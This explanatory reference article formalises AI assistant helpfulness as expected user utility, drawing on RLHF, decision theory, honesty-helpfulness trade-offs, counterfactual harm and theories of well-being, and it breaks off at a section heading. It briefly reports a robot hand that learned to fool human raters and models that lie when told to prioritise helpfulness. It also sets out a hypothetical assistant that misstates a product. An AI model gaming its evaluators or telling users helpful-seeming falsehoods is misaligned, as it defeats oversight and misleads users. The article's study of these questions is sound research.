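# Helpfulness as Expected User Utility, and Its Estimation from Preference Data

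## Prompts, responses, utility and preference labels

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests in ordinary language, and their developers train them to be helpful. Helpfulness here means, roughly, how much good an assistant's answers do for the people who ask for them. Developers can't determine this from the text of an answer alone, so they estimate it, largely by asking people or other AI models which of two answers is better.

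Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two possible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The first bluntly tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second begins with sympathy, then suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. We need a way to decide which answer is more helpful.

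One could ask the user tonight, ask an experienced speaker, or wait to see how the presentation goes, and these methods may disagree. The user may find the warm answer comforting but do better with the blunt one, and even after the presentation nobody can know how it would have gone with the other answer. Some requests are easier to judge, such as a question about who the president of the United States is, where an answer is right or wrong. Lambert contrasts that question with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two assistants wrote different poems, and no fact settles which is better. Requests of this second kind are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how contractors sorted prompts that customers had sent to early OpenAI models. About 46% asked the model to generate text and 11% to brainstorm,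 while only 15% asked it to answer a question.

### Prompt, response, policy

The user's message is the prompt, x, and the model's answer is the response, y. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get the warm answer one time and the blunt one the next. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy, π, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A policy might give the warm answer with probability 0.7 and the blunt one with 0.3. Training a model to be more helpful means making better responses more probable.

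### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to a person or group, and it ranks one thing against another without grading either. A preference label records one such comparison, in which a judge chose one of two responses to the same prompt as the better. The judge is often an annotator whom the developer pays and who usually did not write the prompt. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct. If both responses are wrong, the label records only that the judge found one less bad.

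Utility assigns numbers to such evaluations. Economists once used the word to mean pleasure. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In modern decision theory, a utility function is usually just a numerical representation of someone's preferences. User utility, u(x, y), instead represents how good response y to prompt x is for the user who asked. This definition leaves open whether that good consists in pleasure, getting what one prefers, or something else.

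Utility can be ordinal or cardinal, whatever it consists in. Ordinal utility represents only the order of a user's preferences. If a user ranks four responses from worst to best, the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 5 represent that ranking as well as 0, 2, 4 and 10 do. Cardinal utility also represents the distances between responses, so it can be used to compare the step from the third response to the fourth with the step from the second to the third.

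The distances between utilities matter because a policy can give different responses to the same prompt. Policies are therefore compared by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one policy gives responses worth 2 and 4, each half the time, its expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If another gives responses worth 0 and 5, each half the time, its expected value is 2.5, so the first policy looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the user's ranking of the responses the same but raises the second policy's expected value to 5, so the second now looks better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses these numbers to show that averages of merely ordinal utilities are meaningless. Even a complete and accurate ranking of responses may therefore not determine which of two policies is better for the user.

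Decision theorists usually recover the distances by offering gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The theorist offers this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until the two offers seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Changing them doesn't affect which policy has the higher expected value. If we multiply all the values in the first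 comparison of the two policies by four and add one, the expected values become 13 and 11, in the same order as before.

Annotators compare two responses and pick one, so they face no such gambles. Some developers also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface that used an eight-point scale for this, though the developers reduced the answers to a plain choice before training on them. Labels in that form are ordinal, so estimating distances between responses from many of them requires a further assumption about how people choose. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which links the probability of each choice to the difference between the two responses' scores.

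### From labels to a trained model

The best-known way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps. First, developers collect feedback by having people mark which of two model responses is better. Second, they use these labels to fit a reward model, r(x, y), a separate model that gives each response a numerical score, so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Third, they train the policy. It produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

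Ouyang and colleagues used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the reward model on those rankings. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3's. Like the rankings used in training, these comparisons measure what labelers preferred. Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

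RLHF has since become one stage among several. Developers also train models to imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, still includes training against a learned reward model to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. For this stage, it reuses an existing reward model instead of collecting new labels, so it inherits whatever judgments went into that model's training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the feedback in place of people. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents RLAIF as an answer to the difficulty of scaling up human annotation.

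### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did much to establish the word "helpful" in this area of research with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria because they are simple and memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from an AI system, but they conceded that all three are somewhat subjective.

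"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" explains helpfulness in words, without a formula. A helpful assistant clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, concisely and efficiently, as long as that is not harmful. It asks for details when it needs them and responds with suitable sensitivity. Ideally, it also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it might suggest a different approach to a user who wants to build a website in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. An appendix describes helpfulness more broadly, as always trying to do what is in people's best interests.

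The two glosses can conflict. If the panicking user asks for a rehearsal plan that lasts until dawn, an efficient attempt at the task produces the plan, but sleep may be in the user's best interests. Askell and colleagues did not settle which ranking of outcomes should count in such cases. Their candidates include people's preferences, idealized preferences and wellbeing, and they expected that developers would have to make choices that implicitly favour one over another.

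The boundary between helpfulness and harmlessness is also partly a matter of convenience. If failing to act in someone's best interests counts as harming them, the two criteria are equivalent for that person. Askell and colleagues kept them separate because active harm and withheld benefit are easier to tell apart in practice. A different conflict arises when someone asks for help building a bomb to use against others. User utility covers only the good of the person asking, so a response can score high on it even when no developer should want that response.

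Askell and colleagues collected preference data without a formula for helpfulness. They showed people two responses and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. Each person applied their own understanding of "helpful", but only their choice was recorded. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same three criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and defined helpfulness as helping users solve their task.

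No standard definition has emerged since. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that the meaning of helpfulness varies with the field. For a general assistant it is a clear attempt at the task, while in education it can mean finding the best learning strategy for a particular student. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company's account of how it wants its models to behave, helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and is not naive instruction-following or pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and says that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgments. Both companies aim at more than what a user likes at first sight, which makes the aim harder to measure with labels based on first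 impressions.

### Benefit, judgment and score

"Helpful" can refer to three things about a response. The first is its benefit, or how much better off it actually makes the user. For the nervous speaker, this depends on the night's sleep, the presentation and its consequences. The second is a person's judgment of the response, such as when an annotator reads both answers and picks the warm one, or a user presses a thumbs-up button. People usually make these judgments before they know the consequences. The third is the score that a reward model computes for the response after training on many such judgments, say 1.8 for the warm answer and 0.6 for the blunt one.

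Annotators can misjudge whether an output is beneficial. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment that used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The annotators saw only flat images of the scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where they could not tell that it wasn't approaching the object. This could happen even without an error in the reward model, because the annotators' approval was already an unreliable measure of whether the hand was doing its job.

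A reward model's score can misstate people's judgments, because the model has to extrapolate from the pairs they compared to responses that nobody has judged. The score also rates a single response, whereas the judgment compared two. *Rufus-Air* reports that its reward model gave high positive scores to both the chosen and the rejected responses in one public collection of human preferences. A high score therefore does not show that anyone preferred the response to the one it was paired with.

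Training optimizes only the reward model's score. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model learns from human approval, not from a true measure of how desirable a response is, so a policy can gain reward when a response looks better than it is. How much a higher score benefits the user depends on how closely human judgments match the actual benefit and how closely the score matches those judgments. The rest of this reference examines both relationships, starting with an exact definition of the benefit that the labels are supposed to track.

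## Helpfulness defined as the user's expected utility

Askell and colleagues explained helpfulness in words. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for it, drawn from the study of conversation. The philosopher H. P. Grice proposed in 1975 that speakers follow a set of maxims, including "Be relevant", which scholars have since interpreted in several ways. Liu and colleagues adopt the interpretation that an utterance is relevant if it improves the listener's next decision. An answer is then helpful to the extent that the user chooses well after reading it.

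### One answer and the decision that follows

Suppose a user has to choose among several actions and does not know the true state of the world. The user starts with a probability P(w) for each possible state w. On reading the response y, the user believes it, drops every state in which y would be false, and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one:

P(w | y) = P(w) / P(y) if y is true in w, and 0 if it is not.

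P(y) is the total probability that the user had given to the states in which y is true. Each action a has a reward R(a, w), which depends on the state. Since the user does not know the state, the best they can do is to average the reward over the states that remain. This gives the action's apparent value:

V(a | y) = Σ P(w | y) R(a, w), summed over the states w.

The user then picks an action, and is more likely to pick one with a higher apparent value:

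q(a | y) ∝ exp(k V(a | y)).

If k is 0, the user picks at random. As k grows, the user comes closer to always picking the action that looks best. The helpfulness of the response is the reward that this behaviour brings on average in the true state, w₀:

Helpfulness of y = Σ q(a | y) R(a, w₀), summed over the actions a.

The user chooses actions by their apparent value, but helpfulness depends only on their true rewards. A response that makes a bad action look good therefore scores badly, even if the user is pleased with it at the time.

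Liu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a tour guide and a tourist choosing one of three mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and pattern adds to a mushroom's value, but the tourist doesn't. Green adds 2, red adds 0, blue takes away 2, and spots add 1. The best mushroom in the patch is red with spots, and the worst is blue with stripes. The true statement "Spots are +1" helps the tourist choose the best mushroom, and so does the false statement "Spots are +2". "Red is 0" and "Green is +2" are true but don't help.

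Suppose there are only two mushrooms, a spotted red one worth 1 and a plain blue one worth −2. Let k be 1, and let the tourist at first expect every feature to be worth 0. Without advice, the tourist picks each mushroom half the time, for an average value of −0.5.

| Guide's statement | True? | Chance of picking the red one | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| "Spots are +2" | No | 0.88 | 0.64 |
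| "Red is 0" | Yes | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| "Green is +2" | Yes | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The exaggeration has higher expected utility because this tourist does not always pick the mushroom that looks best, and a larger apparent difference makes the right choice more likely. A true statement can also be harmful. If the spotted mushroom in the patch is blue, "Spots are +1" makes the tourist more likely to pick it, even though it is worth −1.

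### The shopper who wants an 8K television

In most ordinary cases, falsehoods hurt the user. Suppose a shopper asks an online store's assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and the store has none. The assistant can falsely say that one of its televisions has 8K (response A) or truthfully say that none does (response B). The shopper buys a television with probability 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B, since a few shoppers buy one anyway. A television without 8K is useless to this shopper, so buying one has utility −1 and not buying has utility 0.

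Expected utility of A = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8

Expected utility of B = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1

B is the more helpful response, by 0.7. We can also infer the shopper's beliefs from the purchase probabilities. With k at 1, the purchase probability of 0.8 after A means that buying looks about 1.4 better than not buying. After B, buying looks about 2.2 worse. The true value of buying is −1 in both cases, and the shopper views the purchase more favorably after A, the less helpful response.

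Some good answers don't improve a decision. A poem about a goldfish doesn't help anyone decide anything, and sympathy may comfort a nervous speaker who would have rehearsed in the same way without it. Other models of conversation define utility in ways that don't require a better decision. The model of polite speech in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) includes a social utility, which is roughly how good the listener will feel about what the speaker conveys. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) leaves out the decision and measures an utterance's utility by how far it shifts the listener's probabilities. That may be a reasonable account of communication, but it would be a poor measure of benefit, because response A would score well for shifting the shopper's beliefs a long way in the wrong direction.

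Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, keep the decision but allow it to be very abstract. People often ask why something happened with no particular choice in mind. For such cases the authors imagine a game in which the listener has to change the outcome in a range of hypothetical situations, and an explanation is good if it helps the listener to win. This works for explanations, though it is hard to see what the game would be for a poem. The simplest remedy is to count everything that may follow from a response, including the user's pleasure or comfort. If o is one such outcome and v(o) is its value to the user, then

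u(x, y) = Σ P(o | x, y) v(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Liu and colleagues' formula is the special case in which the only outcomes that matter are the rewards of the user's next action.

### From one answer to a whole policy

A developer has to choose a policy, which will answer many prompts from many people. The helpfulness of a policy π is its expected user utility:

U(π) = Σ P(i, x) π(y | x) uᵢ(x, y), summed over users i, prompts x and responses y.

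P(i, x) is the share of all requests in which user i sends prompt x, and uᵢ is that user's utility. If a policy gives the television shopper response A 30% of the time and response B otherwise, its expected utility on this prompt is 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.31. Training the policy to give A less often raises this value towards −0.1. The user's expected utility is also the objective in assistance games, which model a machine serving a person whose aims it has to infer.

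The formula contains four averages, over outcomes, responses, prompts and users, and each of them takes something for granted.

Calculating expected utility requires a probability for each outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, we can read these probabilities as objective chances, as a person's own degrees of belief, or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. A shopper who has just read response A thinks that the television has 8K, so using the shopper's own beliefs would make A an excellent answer. The probabilities must instead be the real chances, or a well-informed person's best estimate of them.

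One also has to decide how far ahead to look, which matters a great deal for honesty. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had already studied the formula that Liu and colleagues use. Their opening example is a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who cares only about giving information might as well mention a passing cloud. A speaker who wants a particular action might say "Cross after that car passes!" A speaker who wants the friend to choose well might say "Look both ways!", which is also good advice at the next street.

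In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a speaker sent one message about the value of a colour or shape to a listener, who then chose among three objects. When the speaker tried to maximise the listener's reward from that one choice, only 36% of the messages were true. The listener earned 1.28 on average, against 0.54 with a speaker who cared only about accurate beliefs. But when the listener used the same beliefs to choose from other sets of three objects, the average fell to 0.52 and the advantage disappeared. When the speaker instead considered all nine possible objects before choosing a message, 53% of the messages were true and the average over all the sets rose to 0.95. A speaker who always chose the best message, instead of usually doing so, sent only true messages and raised the average to 1.28. When that speaker considered only three objects, slightly less than half of its messages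 were true.

The simulated listener believes everything and never learns to distrust the speaker, so if anything the simulations overstate the benefit of lying. They still suggest that many falsehoods look helpful only because the calculation stops after one decision.

Averaging over responses ignores how much their utility varies, although each user sees only one response. Averaging over prompts requires a choice of which prompts to include and how often. A sample of last year's prompts shows what people asked last year's model, and they may have avoided requests that it handled badly. Rare requests count for little unless the stakes are high. If one request in ten thousand concerns a dangerous combination of medicines, a bad answer to it must do ten thousand times as much harm as a clumsy email to count equally in the total.

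Averaging utility over users assumes that one person's utility is comparable with another's, but individual preferences don't guarantee this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and would accept the same gambles among the three cities. Even so, one might love Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option.

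### Why take an expectation at all

A policy whose responses are worth 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same expected utility as one whose responses are always worth 0. A cautious user might well prefer the second policy, so developers would need a reason to look only at the average.

The standard defence is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns one person's preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem places four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences:

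- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the person likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then they like C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the person likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, they also like a chance of B at least as much as an equal chance of A, when both gambles give the same thing otherwise.

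Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the person's utilities, and the preferences determine them except for the scale and the zero point. Because the ratio of two utilities changes with the zero point, the shopper's scores of −0.8 for A and −0.1 for B don't mean that A is eight times as bad as B.

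Continuity may seem the least plausible of the four axioms, because many people would refuse any gamble between losing their life and gaining $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death.

Completeness is harder to defend. Someone choosing between becoming a dancer and becoming a doctor in a remote region may neither prefer one career nor find them equally good. A user may likewise be unable to rank a comforting answer against a blunt one. Many philosophers accept that rationality does not require people to rank every pair of options. A common reply is that it should at least be possible to fill the gaps without contradiction. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because there may be many ways to fill them, and different ways can favour different policies.

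Another reply is that people who violate the axioms can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone is willing to swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C enough to pay to swap back. After three trades, this person has A again and less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that these arguments, unlike the theorem, need substantive assumptions about how people would act, and that the argument for completeness relies on one that is probably false. This objection seems right as far as it goes. Anyone can check von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, but whether a user's preferences should satisfy the axioms is still debatable.

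The best-known objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. It involves two choices in which the payoffs depend on one ticket drawn from 100. In the first choice, one option pays $2400 whatever happens, and the other pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2400. In the second choice, one option pays $2400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people then choose the option that pays $2500.

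No assignment of utilities fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring the certain $2400 means that u($2400) is greater than 0.33 u($2500) + 0.66 u($2400), so 0.34 u($2400) is greater than 0.33 u($2500). The second choice means that 0.34 u($2400) is less than 0.33 u($2500).

One reply is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2400 is worse than simply winning nothing, because it brings regret. If we describe the two outcomes separately, the contradiction disappears. But with fine enough descriptions, any preferences can be made to satisfy the axioms, which then rule nothing out. The other usual reply is that people who violate independence would, in some series of choices, have to act against their own preferences. Gustafsson shows in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that how well this argument works depends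 on which version of independence one wants to defend.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two ideas of utility. If utilities are whatever numbers represent a person's preferences, they already reflect any caution the person has. If utility measures how good an outcome is, maximising its average means being risk-neutral about that goodness, which the theorem does not require. User utility measures how good a response is, so even someone who accepts all four axioms needs a separate argument for averaging it.

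Thoma offers an argument that depends on who is choosing. A rescue centre can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. The safe option seems reasonable for a coordinator who faces this choice once, even though the risky one saves 1.5 people on average. Now suppose someone has to set a rule for a hundred such cases. The safe rule saves 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average. Insisting on the safe rule now looks unreasonable, because the chance that the risky rule saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%.

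A developer is like whoever sets the rule, so there is a good case for averaging over a large number of responses. But Thoma's calculation assumes that the hundred outcomes are independent. If a policy contains a false belief about televisions, every shopper who asks will get the same bad answer, and having many shoppers does not reduce that risk. Each user also still faces a single gamble. Thoma argues that a system acting on behalf of its user should sometimes be cautious where its designer would not be, and that users could perhaps set the level of caution themselves. Defining helpfulness as expected user utility adopts the developer's point of view instead.

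### Falsehoods that help

Looking further ahead removes some helpful falsehoods but not all of them. There may be no later decision for the false belief to spoil. Liu and colleagues deal with this by giving honesty its own score, +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The speaker then maximises a mixture of the two:

λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty.

The weight λ runs from 0, where only truth matters, to 1, where only helpfulness matters. In the patch of two mushrooms, the exaggeration about spots is 0.45 more helpful than the truth but loses 2 points of honesty, so it scores higher than the truth only if λ is above about 0.82. That threshold depends on the units. Doubling all the mushroom rewards while making the tourist half as sensitive to them would double the gain from lying and leave the penalty unchanged. The theorem does not fix the unit of utility, so a value of λ means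 little until someone chooses that unit.

People seem to make trade-offs of this sort. In the experiments reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), participants gave up truthfulness for relevance by degrees rather than always putting one first. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests on seven language models. When the models could choose any statement, the estimates of λ ranged from 0.15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.90 for a chat version of LLaMA 2 that reasoned before answering. GPT-4 was always truthful and generally helpful, so the conflict was avoidable in this setting. The researchers could compare two models before and after RLHF, which made both more truthful and more helpful. They then made the conflict unavoidable by offering models a choice between one given statement and silence. Under neutral instructions,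 GPT-4 Turbo refused to make false statements however helpful they were, but it made some of them when told to focus on helpfulness.

Helpfulness is better defined without the honesty score. If the score were included, the total would no longer measure how much good a response does the user, and a true but useless remark about green mushrooms would count as more helpful than silence. Askell and colleagues made honesty a separate criterion, and a developer can still refuse to trade it for helpfulness.

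### Costs to other people

User utility counts only the effects on the person asking. If a restaurant owner asks for twenty convincing fake reviews that complain about a competitor, a response that writes them skilfully may therefore score high. Liu and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to weigh helping the listener against harming others.

Subtracting other people's losses from the user's gains would measure benefit to society, which may well be what a developer should care about most. But it would be odd to tell the restaurant owner that a refusal was the most helpful response available. The alternative is to maximise expected user utility within limits that protect other people. Absolute limits work badly when there is risk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, very many acts have some tiny chance of killing an innocent person, so a rule that put avoiding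 this above everything else would have strange results. For example, it would probably forbid giving driving directions. Setting a workable limit means deciding how likely and how serious a harm must be, which involves much the same weighing as subtraction would.

### Better off than what?

The figure of −0.1 for response B may seem too low for a truthful answer. Whether B helps the shopper depends on what would have happened without it. Harding and colleagues account for this by measuring how good an explanation is as the listener's expected utility after hearing it, minus their expected utility without it.

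If half of all shoppers would have bought a useless television without an answer, the baseline is −0.5. Response B then improves expected utility by 0.4, and response A lowers it by 0.3. If none of them would have bought one, even B does slight harm. The baseline doesn't affect which response is better, because we subtract the same amount from both. But a developer who wants to know whether the assistant helps people at all needs a baseline, and has to decide whether the alternative is silence, a web search or a call to a friend.

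*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses two medical treatments to illustrate a deeper problem that baselines raise. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, so if patients care only about survival, the expected utilities are too. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

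Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the utility a person loses compared with some default action, such as no treatment, and its benefit as the utility the person gains. Both are averages over what might have happened to the same person under the default, and gains in some cases do not cancel losses in others. The expected utility of an action minus that of the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Adding the same amount to both benefit and harm does not change expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between causing a harm and forgoing a benefit of the same size.

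The same thing can happen to the television shopper. Suppose again that half of all shoppers would buy a useless television if they got no answer. One truthful wording dissuades 40% of all shoppers from buying and persuades nobody to buy. Another wording dissuades everyone who would have bought, but confuses a further 10% of all shoppers into buying. Either way, 10% end up with a useless television, so the expected utility is −0.1 and the sales figures are identical.

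Richens and colleagues propose maximising a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, where h is the harm and λ now measures aversion to it. With λ at 1, the careful wording still scores −0.1, while the confusing one falls to −0.2. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment effect by only 2%.

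Harm aversion and risk aversion lead to different behavior. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to whatever it returns. A risk-averse assistant, which penalizes variable returns, never takes this option. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as though it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return.

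The penalty is hard to apply, however. It requires a default action, and the choice of default can decide whether an action counts as harmful. It also depends on what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Nobody can observe this, so estimating it takes a causal model or at least bounds on the possible answers. Richens and colleagues prove that objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including reward models trained on user feedback, cannot avoid the problem in general. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective causes needless harm, even if the system is retrained in the new conditions. The proof does not establish how often an assistant would meet such a change.

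Harm indifference is less clearly a fault in the definition of helpfulness. A patient who cares only about surviving has an 80% chance with either treatment, so they have no selfish reason to prefer one. The doctor does have a reason to prefer treatment 1, because some of the deaths under treatment 2 are caused by the doctor. On this reading, the penalty is a rule about how an assistant should behave, like honesty, and is not part of the measure of benefit. But Alice may mind losing money through her assistant's interference more than losing the same sum to the market. If that makes the loss worse for her, its cause should count in her utility.

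## What "utility to the user" can mean

The formula for expected user utility uses a number, u(x, y), for how good each response is for the user, but does not specify how to determine it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a person's life go well, and their answers mostly fall into four groups. People may benefit from getting what they want, from getting what they would want if they knew more, from having good experiences, or from having certain goods whether or not they want them.

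### Getting what one wants

On the simplest reading, u represents the user's current preferences. Response y has higher utility than response y′ exactly when the user prefers the consequences of y to those of y′.

The best argument for this reading is that it lets users differ. If one person wants the goldfish poem to be funny and another wants it to be wistful, the developer can serve both without a theory of poetry or of the good life. People's choices also provide evidence of their preferences. Economists call preferences inferred from choices alone revealed preferences.

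But choices can rest on mistakes. The shopper who believed the store's false claim bought the television only because they thought it had 8K resolution. A defender can answer that the shopper wanted an 8K television, and that buying this one did not satisfy that preference. This seems right, but it means we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believed.

Two cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) are harder to answer. In one, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want them to recover. The stranger later recovers, but you never meet again or hear of it. Your desire has been fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that your own life has gone any better. One reply is that only desires about one's own life count. This excludes your desire about the stranger, but it is hard to say whether it also excludes a parent's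 desire for their grown-up children to do well.

In the other case, someone offers to addict you to a drug and supply it free for life. The drug gives no pleasure, but each morning you wake with a very strong desire for it, which you satisfy at once. If u adds up satisfied desires, the addiction is a great benefit. Parfit considers the reply that we should look instead at people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This reply works as long as the drug doesn't change those preferences.

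### What one would want with better information

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those that show in behaviour, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this reading, u represents the user's true preferences rather than their manifest ones. Harsanyi thought each person remained the judge of their own good, because the standard is still what that person would want.

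The correction is most attractive when the user makes a request only because they lack one fact. For example, a patient with a cold who asks how to get antibiotics wants to recover, and would drop the request after learning that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

Full information is much harder to define when the choice is between ways of living. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that descriptions are not enough, because a person must know what each life is like from the inside. Living the possible lives one after another may not provide that knowledge. Part of what it is like to live an Amish life may be having known no other, and someone who remembers a dozen other lives cannot have that experience. If the person instead forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, it is doubtful that they could compare them from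 a single stable point of view.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that anyone who could take in all this information would have a very different mind and character from the actual user, so it is unclear why the user should care what that person wants. Peter Railton had suggested asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. This avoids some odd results, such as concluding that an encyclopedia is useless to the user because the informed self already knows everything, but it doesn't explain why the informed self's preferences should determine what is useful to the user.

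These objections are strongest when someone is choosing between whole ways of life. A person can learn that antibiotics won't cure a cold without having experienced other ways of life. But Parfit's stranger is a problem even in small choices, because better information would not make you stop wishing for the stranger's recovery.

### The quality of experience

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin separated two meanings of utility in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. If h(t) is the quality of a person's experience at moment t, positive when pleasant and negative when unpleasant, the experienced utility of an outcome is the total over time:

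v(o) = ∫ h(t) dt.

This scale needs a real zero, a point where experience is neither good nor bad, because without one nobody could tell whether another hour of an experience would add to the total or subtract from it. The utilities that decision theorists infer from choices between gambles don't need a real zero.

The best support for this reading comes from choices that bring people more pain and no benefit. In an experiment that the three authors discuss, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. The extra 30 seconds added pain but made the ending less painful, and people judge such episodes largely by their worst moment and their end. It seems reasonable to call this choice a mistake.

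Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the usual counterexample. The machine would give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had. Some of this reluctance may be attachment to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and roughly half of those told nothing about their real life wanted to stay. That weakens the example, but the other half would still give up pleasant experiences for real ones.

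### Goods that don't depend on being wanted

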